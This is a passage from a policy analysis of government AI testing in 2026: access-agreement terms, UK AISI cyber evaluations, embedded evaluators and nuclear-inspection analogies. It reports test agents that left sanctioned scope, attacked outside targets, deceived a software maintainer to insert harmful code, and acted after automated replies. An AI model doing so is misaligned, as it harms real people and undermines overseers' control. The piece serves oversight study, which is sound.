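A developer can satisfy the weak clause with a model already on sale, or with an early version it will never sell. METR ran into the second problem when it tested Model 3 Early and Anthropic released a different version. The executive order defines its scope more clearly, but it covers only cyber capabilities. A model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen may fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

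The order also relies on the developer to ask whether a model is covered, so a company that never asks may keep a dangerous model out of the process without breaking any promise. Because the testing period ends with a planned release to partners, it is unclear what happens to a model that the company uses only internally. Such a model can still do harm, as the break-ins during developers' own tests showed.

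**Notice and time.** "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that allows two days complies. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days. If the evaluation takes the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, at most two working days remain for setting up or repeating tests. The 14 days that some industry officials wanted would have been ten working days, and the 90 days in the draft would have been about 64.

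The agreement also needs to specify when the testing period starts. If it starts when the developer sends a password, a week lost to failed logins counts as testing time. The institute needs advance notice too, because it has to reserve staff and computers before the model arrives. If two developers launch models in the same month without warning, the institute may have only half a team to test each one.

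**Safeguards.** NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards, but this doesn't show that the agreements require them to. If the agreements don't, a developer could withhold such a version of its most worrying model. Testers also need the version that will be sold, because they can't check claims about safeguards using only a version with reduced safeguards. The developer may still be adjusting its filters shortly before launch, in which case the version to be sold will arrive last and get the least testing.

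**Confidentiality.** The White House order calls for "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Developers need such rules, for the reasons given in the previous section. A confidentiality clause that covers everything goes too far, because the institute then can't reveal that the developer refused a request or supplied the wrong version of the model. Readers of the system card would then see that a government body tested the model and assume the test went normally.

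The institute also needs to keep its test questions secret. Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI models, developed a 600-question chemistry test with CAISSI. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that the questions had to be ones the models had never seen, because models learn widely distributed tests. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to record the questions, so the agreement should forbid it to keep them or train on them.

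When an agreement requires both sides to consent to publication, the developer can block unfavorable reports. Suppose an institute tests ten models and finds serious problems in three. If the developers of those three refuse consent, the public sees only the seven favorable reports. Readers could notice that three reports were missing, and draw their own conclusions, if they knew which ten models the institute had tested. The existence of a test should therefore never be confidential. CAISI had disclosed more than 40 evaluations by May, but it did not name the models, so readers could not tell which products were missing a report.

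Even if a developer consents to publication, the government can stop it. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the executive order took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Even the best publication clause can't prevent this, because it binds the developer and not the institute's superiors. But a public clause that promises a report within 30 days of release can still help a little, because everyone can see when the report is late.

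**Sharing with agencies and allies.** An institute that finds a model able to attack power stations has to tell the people who defend them. CAISI already has a way to do this within the government. According to NIST, its TRAINS Taskforce brings together experts from several agencies who regularly comment on evaluations. If an access agreement doesn't cover sharing, officials may waste days asking lawyers whether they can pass on a warning.

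A clause that allows sharing with any "relevant partner" is too broad. Developers have reason to fear that an agency will use what it learns against them in an unrelated dispute. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that a government role in choosing trusted partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. A developer in such a dispute will be more open with testers if the agreement restricts the use of test findings to safety. The agreement also needs an exception for evidence of a crime, so that this restriction doesn't protect a company that breaks the law.

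Allies depend even more on clauses that permit sharing. Neither the British government nor the European Union would tell Axios whether it expected to count as a trusted partner under the American framework. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement with Britain to share information on new AI capabilities and risks and on good testing practice. But an agreement between two governments doesn't release UK AISI from a promise to keep a developer's information confidential. The developer has to permit the sharing in its own agreement with the institute. A reasonable compromise would let an ally see the findings and the test methods but not the model.

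The published British memoranda contain no terms on containment. In UK AISI's July 2026 incident, test agents acted against real people and organizations, which shows why such terms matter. If a clause requires only "reasonable precautions", the developer and the institute can argue afterward about whether open internet access was reasonable. Agreeing on isolation rules would settle that question before the test.

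ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for developers to follow when incidents occur during training and evaluation. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, notifying the government and confirming containment before agents resume work. A government institute could accept the same duties in its access agreements.

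Liability is harder to settle because an agreement between a developer and an institute can't take away the rights of a hospital whose computers an escaped agent has damaged. It can only determine which of the two ultimately pays. One sensible rule would make the institute pay when it failed to follow the isolation rules, and the developer pay when it knew of a dangerous behavior and didn't warn the testers. Putting all the risk on the developer would give it a good reason to refuse to provide unprotected versions, while a single accident could use up the institute's budget if it bore all the risk.

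**Response to findings.** NIST says CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements". According to Transformer, no developer or federal agency is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. A developer that has promised only to consider feedback can read a report just before a launch and go ahead anyway. A clause requiring a written reply wouldn't stop the launch either, but it would create a dated record that the company knew about the problem, which could matter later to a court or an insurer. Developers will object that testers are sometimes wrong, so the clause should let them dispute a finding if they give reasons.

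**Ending the agreement.** A developer that can leave at any time can do so when it expects a bad result. The memorandum between the UK government and Google DeepMind runs for 36 months, until December 2028, but is voluntary throughout. The texts of the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic have no end date or notice period. A public notice period would make a sudden exit embarrassing and give the institute time to finish its tests, though it wouldn't keep an unwilling company in the agreement.

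Governments can also change their policies. The Trump administration renegotiated agreements less than two years old, and CAISI had no permanent legal basis that would have protected them. A strong clause would require both sides to publish any change to the terms.

### A timetable for one fictional model

The following timetable uses an invented model, Heron, and invented figures. The agreement gives a government institute access to Heron for "up to 30 days" before release but doesn't specify which version. The testers want to know whether Heron can break into a simulated company network, and they can run the test eight times per working day.

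| Day | What happens | Runs on the version for sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | The developer supplies version A with its filters on. It plans to launch on day 31. | 0 |
| 8 (Monday) | After a week of requests, the testers get version A without filters and start work. | 0 |
| 19 (Friday) | Version A has broken in once in 80 runs. The testers inform the developer. | 0 |
| 22 (Monday) | The developer supplies version B, which it has trained further and intends to sell. | 0 |
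| 24 (Wednesday) | The testers have connected version B to their tools and start again. | 0 |
| 30 (Tuesday) | Version B has completed 40 runs without breaking in. | 40 |
| 31 (Wednesday) | The developer releases version B. | 40 |

Suppose version B succeeds in 2% of runs. The chance of seeing no success in 40 independent runs is then 0.98^40, or about 45%. If the developer had supplied the final version without filters by day 8, the testers could have used all 17 remaining working days and done 136 runs, which would have reduced their chance of missing the problem to about 6%.

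A short window has the same effect even if no version arrives late. If the window lasts 14 days and the testers lose the first week in the same way, they have five working days left, which is enough for 40 runs and again leaves a 45% chance of missing the problem. With a seven-day window, they would make no runs at all.

The developer can now truthfully write in its system card that a government institute had access to Heron for 30 days and never saw the released version break in. Readers can't tell how little this shows unless they know that the version changed and that version A succeeded once.

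Under the strong clauses, the testers would set up their tools on version A before the testing period started. They would then have 20 working days with the final version, enough for 160 runs, which would leave about a 4% chance of missing the problem. Repairs and a retest would take five working days each, bringing the total to 30 working days, or six weeks. That is longer than the 30 calendar days in the executive order but well within the 90 days in the draft. The retest would allow only 40 runs. If all of them were clean, they could show that a repair hadn't failed completely, but not that it had removed a rare fault, so a major repair should restart the testing period.

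Waiting six weeks puts a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals are about to launch. Part of the testing could take place while trusted partners are already using the model, because the order's 30 days end when the partners get it, not when the public does. If the partners had version B for three weeks before a public launch, the testers could add 120 runs to their 40 and reach the same total of 160. But version B would already be in use outside the company, and the extra runs would help only if the developer left it unchanged and agreed to postpone the public launch over any serious problem the runs revealed.

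## What have government tests found, and did anyone act on the findings?

Most of what outsiders know about government tests of American models comes from Britain, because UK AISI publishes many of its results and CAISI publishes few. The best-documented tests of 2026 concern hacking. In some, UK AISI tested whether a model could take over a simulated company network, and in others it counted how often a model attacked targets outside the exercise.

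| Published | Test | Model | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Took over the network in 3 of 10 runs | 7–65% |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Took over the network in 2 of 10 runs | 3–56% |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | Took over the network in 6 of 10 runs | 26–88% |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Later version of Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 runs | 7–65% |
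| September 2026 | Simulated exercise, internet not mentioned in the rules | GPT-6 Astra | Attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs | 9–15% |
| September 2026 | Same exercise, internet ruled out | GPT-6 Astra | Attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs | 0.05–1.4% |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Took over the target in 11 of 11 completed runs | 72–100% |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Took over the target in 12 of 12 runs | 74–100% |

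### The 32-step network attack

In April 2026, Anthropic said its new Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Gold reports in *'It feels like early COVID'*. A developer could have a commercial reason to exaggerate such a claim, since a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful.

That month UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it process up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) in each attempt. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it at all.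 It got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulation that involves industrial control systems and that no model had completed before, as Shah reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

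Ten runs give only a rough idea of a model's success rate. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed in three or more of ten runs only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed in three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. Rates between these limits fit the result reasonably well. For 6 of 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

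The two intervals overlap so much that the results on The Last Ones don't show that the later version was better. If both versions had the same success rate and finished nine of the 20 runs between them, a gap of three or more successes would appear about 37% of the time. The testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. The success on Cooling Tower is some further evidence of improvement, although a model that fails ten times in a row could have a success rate as high as 31%.

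Even so, three successes refute any claim that the model can't do this, and they matter in practice if an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 30%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%, and even at 7% it is about 30%. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert someone.

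UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. These findings support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable. They don't settle whether a public release would have been too dangerous, which also depends on how well safeguards would have worked and how well potential victims were protected.

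UK AISI's scores on shorter tasks are also easy to overinterpret. On expert-level hacking exercises, Digital Watch reports an average of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, but the institute's earlier post gave Mythos Preview 73%. The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models in Digital Watch's report, so the scores are poor evidence of which model was better.

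The trend across many models is clearer than the ranking of any two. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

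### When a test reached real people

The July 2026 test in which agents acted against real people began as a routine comparison of an old simulated network with a new one. UK AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers' filters were off, and the agents had live internet access so that they could download tools.

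In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived one of its maintainers. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

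Mythos 5 took the unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That figure isn't a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate, even for similar tests, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and other material online for agents working on the same problem, and later agents found and used them. The institute was also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

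The testers had made some mistakes in setting up the exercise. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the problem within the rules. But agents also went outside the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. According to UK AISI, the instructions did not specifically tell the agents to stay off the wider internet or to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

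No one was watching the agents as they worked. The unsanctioned behavior began on July 25, and UK AISI noticed it on July 28 through general security monitoring. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it admits that it didn't reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved.

This incident shows that a public verifier can endanger the public, because it may be running a more dangerous version of a model than any customer can buy. Precautions that were adequate for earlier models may fail with a new one, and nobody knows how dangerous a new model is until it runs, so the institute needs to assume the worst about its abilities before testing them.

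UK AISI changed its own practice as a result. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and the institute said it was introducing live monitoring that could block an agent's actions. It also began checking past evaluations for similar behavior it might have missed, and planned an independent review with METR. UK AISI's updates list an inquiry, published on October 23, into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

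### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of an exercise

UK AISI then built a test to see whether other models would do the same thing. The tested model had to solve a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers and people that the tested model encountered, and the test used no real network.

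The institute ran this test on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) states that Astra is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. Some of OpenAI's evidence comes from simulated work on 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously misaligned behavior in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

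UK AISI's results appear in the same card. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules of the exercise didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) after the institute rewrote the rules to exclude the internet. At the lower rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar exercises could expect about 40 attacks.

UK AISI published a post on September 28 comparing Astra with older models on the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. The article doesn't explain why Astra's rate is so much higher than the 12% in the card. The difference is unlikely to be chance, since the interval for the earlier figure ends at 15%, so the institute probably changed the test, the model version or the way it counted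 attacks.

In this test, Astra did worse than its predecessor at what OpenAI said had improved. OpenAI's claim could still be true, because Astra could stay within its limits more often in ordinary coding and less often in a hard hacking exercise. Astra is also a better hacker, so it might complete more attacks even if it were no more willing to start them, but UK AISI found that it also engaged in unsanctioned activity more often. In Astra's favor, it often asked for permission, which the older models never did. But it sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, even when it had recognized the reply as automated.

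Moving the exercise into a simulation protected the public but made the result harder to interpret. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes noticed real errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly judged that nobody could be hurt, the test is weak evidence of how it would behave on a real network. But UK AISI points out that models in earlier incidents wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted. A model that often makes this mistake is dangerous if it attacks whenever it thinks its surroundings are simulated.

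UK AISI also checked whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research without being asked to, and found no cases. UK AISI warned that both tests covered only a narrow range of bad behavior.

OpenAI released Astra on the day it published these results. The company added monitoring of Astra's use of software tools, and UK AISI noted that the standard safeguards are designed to block the attacks it had seen. The test doesn't show how well they block these attacks, because the institute had switched off the filters against hacking. Without a test of the complete product, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI took an acceptable risk.

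### Zero Energy

OpenAI also rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. UK AISI's hardest network test so far, Zero Energy, is relevant to that rating. UK AISI spent five months building a simulated research company with much stronger defenses than The Last Ones, and chose not to plant a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organizations on computer security, helped review the design.

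The testers told the models what to achieve but gave no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed (an infrastructure problem cut its twelfth short), according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, as Help Net Security reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

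The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. So even specialists in testing these models had underestimated them. It would be unwise for a government to assume that a new test will stay difficult for long.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are much stronger evidence than three in ten, but they come from one unusual network. A setup error gave the models more initial internal access than the testers had intended. The network had automated defenses but no security team to respond, and the testers had turned off one set of protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the filters were also off. But the results may understate what the models could do with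 better tools, a larger budget or a skilled human helper.

UK AISI thinks the models' behavior supports OpenAI's Critical rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. This is a rare case of a government test directly checking a developer's stated capability level and supporting it. The support is only partial, because the rating refers to many well-protected systems and the institute tested one. The test also didn't check the stronger precautions that a Critical rating commits OpenAI to.

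The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, responded to the result with advice published alongside the test. He urged organizations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, repair flaws within hours and prepare to isolate damaged systems. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new, so its value depends on whether organizations take it more seriously this time.

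TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the prime minister had also received the findings when he said, the day before publication, that it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. The timing suggests that the test may have influenced him, though he could have planned the statement anyway.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before the results came out. It replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product had stricter safeguards. Both points are fair, but they mean the public test can't show how safe the product is.

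### Flaws that developers repaired

Developers can respond more directly when testers find a flaw in a safeguard than when they find a dangerous ability, because they can fix the flaw without making the model less useful. The clearest cases in which government testers' findings changed a product came in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had fixed safeguard flaws after British and American government testing. UK AISI published its own account of its work with the two companies that September, describing the work as ongoing and voluntary.

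However, a company's statement that it has fixed a flaw is another safeguard claim that needs verifying. Testers would have to repeat the original attack and then try others, since a developer can block one technique and leave a similar one working. Companies also have more reason to announce the flaws they fixed than the ones they couldn't fix or chose to leave, so a list of repairs doesn't show what share of the findings led to repairs.

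The British government published broader evidence in December 2025. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the science and technology department (DSIT), states that UK AISI could get around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Between generations of models, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

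This is good evidence that some safeguards had become harder to beat, at least for those testers, though several hours is not long for a criminal or a hostile state. It is weaker evidence that government testing caused the improvement, because developers were also improving safeguards on their own. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that protection still varied widely between companies.

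Developers continued to credit UK AISI in 2026. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. A credited flaw is evidence that the testers had enough access to find something the developer had missed or hadn't finished fixing. The lack of credit for CAISI is harder to interpret, because the center may have found nothing new, reported flaws privately, or worked on risks too sensitive for a public card.

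In July 2026, UK AISI reported early lessons from attacking the monitors that leading companies use to watch AI agents inside their own organizations. Such tests may be among the most useful safeguard tests, because a developer can claim that its monitors would catch a misbehaving agent, and outsiders with access only to the public product can't check.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

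The U.S. government's own testers apparently had little input into its most drastic action of 2026 against a released model. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, the public version of Mythos. CNN reporter Gold attributes the controls to concern that people could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the measures were overblown and had no basis in technical facts. The parties later settled the dispute, and the models became widely available.

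CAISI belongs to the same department, and the disagreement was about something it could test. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested the model only days before the model went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer describes CAISI as having only a minor role in the decision. It attributes the outcome to a struggle between people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks.

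Transformer also cites a Politico list of the officials who took part in the first discussions, and Fall isn't on it. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. In this account, technical advice may have helped end the dispute but probably had little to do with how it began. The account relies largely on people describing private discussions, so reporters could have missed an important briefing.

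UK AISI had found a way around every system it had tested, so a bypass alone wasn't enough to single out Anthropic's models. A good test would have helped both sides by showing how much skill and time the bypass took, what the model would do afterward, and whether a rival's model would do the same. Strong measures could have been justified if the bypass gave ordinary users much more dangerous hacking abilities than other products did, but withdrawing the models would have achieved little if users could get similar abilities elsewhere.

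CAISI may have answered some of these questions, but no test report accompanied the controls, so the public can't tell whether it did or judge whether the government was right to impose the controls or to lift them. At about the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Transformer reports that CAISI was peripheral to the decisions on that model too.

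Officials sometimes have good reason to act before a test is complete, such as when a model could help someone attack a hospital tomorrow. But they could publish the evidence afterward, with the dangerous details removed, and state what result would lead them to lift the restrictions. Anthropic would then have had something specific to fix or dispute, and other developers would have learned what the government considered unacceptable.

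The British findings on Zero Energy reached more of the government, partly because the NCSC had helped design the test and could explain what it meant. That doesn't show Britain would have handled the Anthropic dispute better. UK AISI can't order a company to withdraw a model either, and advising network owners is much easier than taking a major product off the market.

### How much did the tests verify?

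These tests measured capabilities more often than they verified claims. The Last Ones measured how far a model could get through a particular attack, and UK AISI would have learned the same thing if Anthropic had never called the model dangerous. Zero Energy came closer to verification because OpenAI had published a capability level with a definition, so the result could be evidence for or against it. The September test addressed an equally specific claim, that Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than its predecessor did, and gave readers reason to doubt that this was true in every setting.

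The institutes' most direct form of verification has been attacking safeguards, because a successful attack can refute a claim that a safeguard is secure. But developers rarely publish claims precise enough to be refuted this way. For example, a model can be "significantly more robust" than the last one even if testers keep finding ways around its safeguards.

The institutes have published much less that would help verify developers' claims about process or security. Testing a model on a simulated network can't show whether its developer ran every test it reported, or whether a thief could copy the model's weights.

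The institutes' overall record is impossible to judge because some of their work is unpublished. NIST confirms that the evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026 included still-unreleased models, but it doesn't report what CAISI found or what the developers did next. CAISI and UK AISI published joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, so public reporting on American models was possible before the administration halted CAISI's reports in June 2026.

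Outsiders cannot tell whether a private finding led a developer to delay a launch, strengthen a filter or abandon a model, or whether it led to nothing. The institutes could publish a yearly count of serious findings, with the number that developers fixed, disputed or ignored and the number of fixes that passed a retest. This would not reveal attack methods or require naming any company.

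## Should inspectors work inside the company? Lessons from nuclear power, banking and telecoms

In September 2026, two AI developers promised to let evaluators from outside organizations work on their premises. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of these embedded evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators were to check that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

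### What the companies have done since

The companies and the evaluators first had to agree on who would control the reports. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited unnamed people who said both companies still wanted strict control over publication on October 5. OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports, and Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions.

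Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15, and they come fairly close to the pledge. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues. METR's other researchers can't see the team's work.

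METR partly contradicted Anthropic in public on November 5, a week after finishing its 11-week study of the company's pace of development. ETV Bharat quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying that this study was separate from the September pledge. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it, held about 15 staff interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the companion study, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*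 (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk.

OpenAI's program is much further from what Altman promised. The company announced it on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four partners are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies how models behave) and Goodfire (which studies their internal workings). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

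| Evaluator | Host | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and attacks on safeguards | Early stage, with limited access and publication rights |
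| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a second project still under discussion |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the means of controlling them | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
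| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The restrictions on talking to staff may be the most harmful. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the company has to be involved before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report something managers were hiding would therefore have to let those managers know. The assessors also can't read the company's internal Slack messages.

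Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The first task in Amodei's pledge was to check whether a company follows its own safety practices. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes Apollo's terms, points out that none of the four projects does this at OpenAI.

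OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. This is a reasonable defense of a pilot, and the assessors will get material that outsiders rarely see, including unreleased models and raw reasoning traces. But needing permission to speak to people outside the list falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised, since few employees need permission to talk to a colleague.

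### Who employs and directs the evaluators?

The evaluators work for their own organizations, but the developers choose those organizations and decide what the evaluators may see. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee also gets the unredacted report, but under the terms no government body does.

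Transluce, like METR in its 11-week study, takes no payment from its host. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it has an obvious reason to keep a business partner happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

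SE Gyges doubts that METR is independent either, because some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and it shares a research center with some of those employees. He also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The second objection is more serious, because METR can disclose friendships and keep the people concerned off a project, but it can't keep working inside Anthropic if the company asks it to leave.

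Older industries have had inspectors on the premises for decades, and most of those inspectors answer to a public body.

### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to build them. The agency employs its own inspectors. A plant's operator has no say in who comes, although a government can refuse a particular inspector.

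The state goes first. It declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant, and the plant's operator keeps a record of everything that enters or leaves. The state sends reports based on these records to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit the plant and compare the reports with the operator's books. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send some samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. About once a year the operator takes stock of all the material on hand, the inspectors check the results, and the books have to balance:

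opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 390 kg and has 127 kg left at the end:

120 + 400 − 390 − 127 = 3 kg

The missing 3 kg may be measurement error, or plutonium stuck in pipes and filters. Suppose the errors in this balance have a standard deviation of 2 kg. If the inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of balances where nothing was taken, they will investigate any gap above about 3.3 kg, so they would not investigate this one. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as a rough measure of what a state needs for one bomb. If somebody had taken that much, the gap would have exceeded the 3.3 kg threshold about 99% of the time.

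This calculation is much less useful at a large plant. For plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA assumes a measurement error of about 1%, which is 80 kg a year at a plant that handles 8,000 kg. The alarm level then rises to about 132 kg, and stealing 8 kg would increase the chance of an alarm from 5% to only 6%. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant could not account for 206 kg of plutonium after about 25 years of operation. It later reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg, and nobody showed that any plutonium had been stolen. Inspectors at such plants have to rely much more on cameras, seals and being on site.

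### What Iraq left out of its declaration

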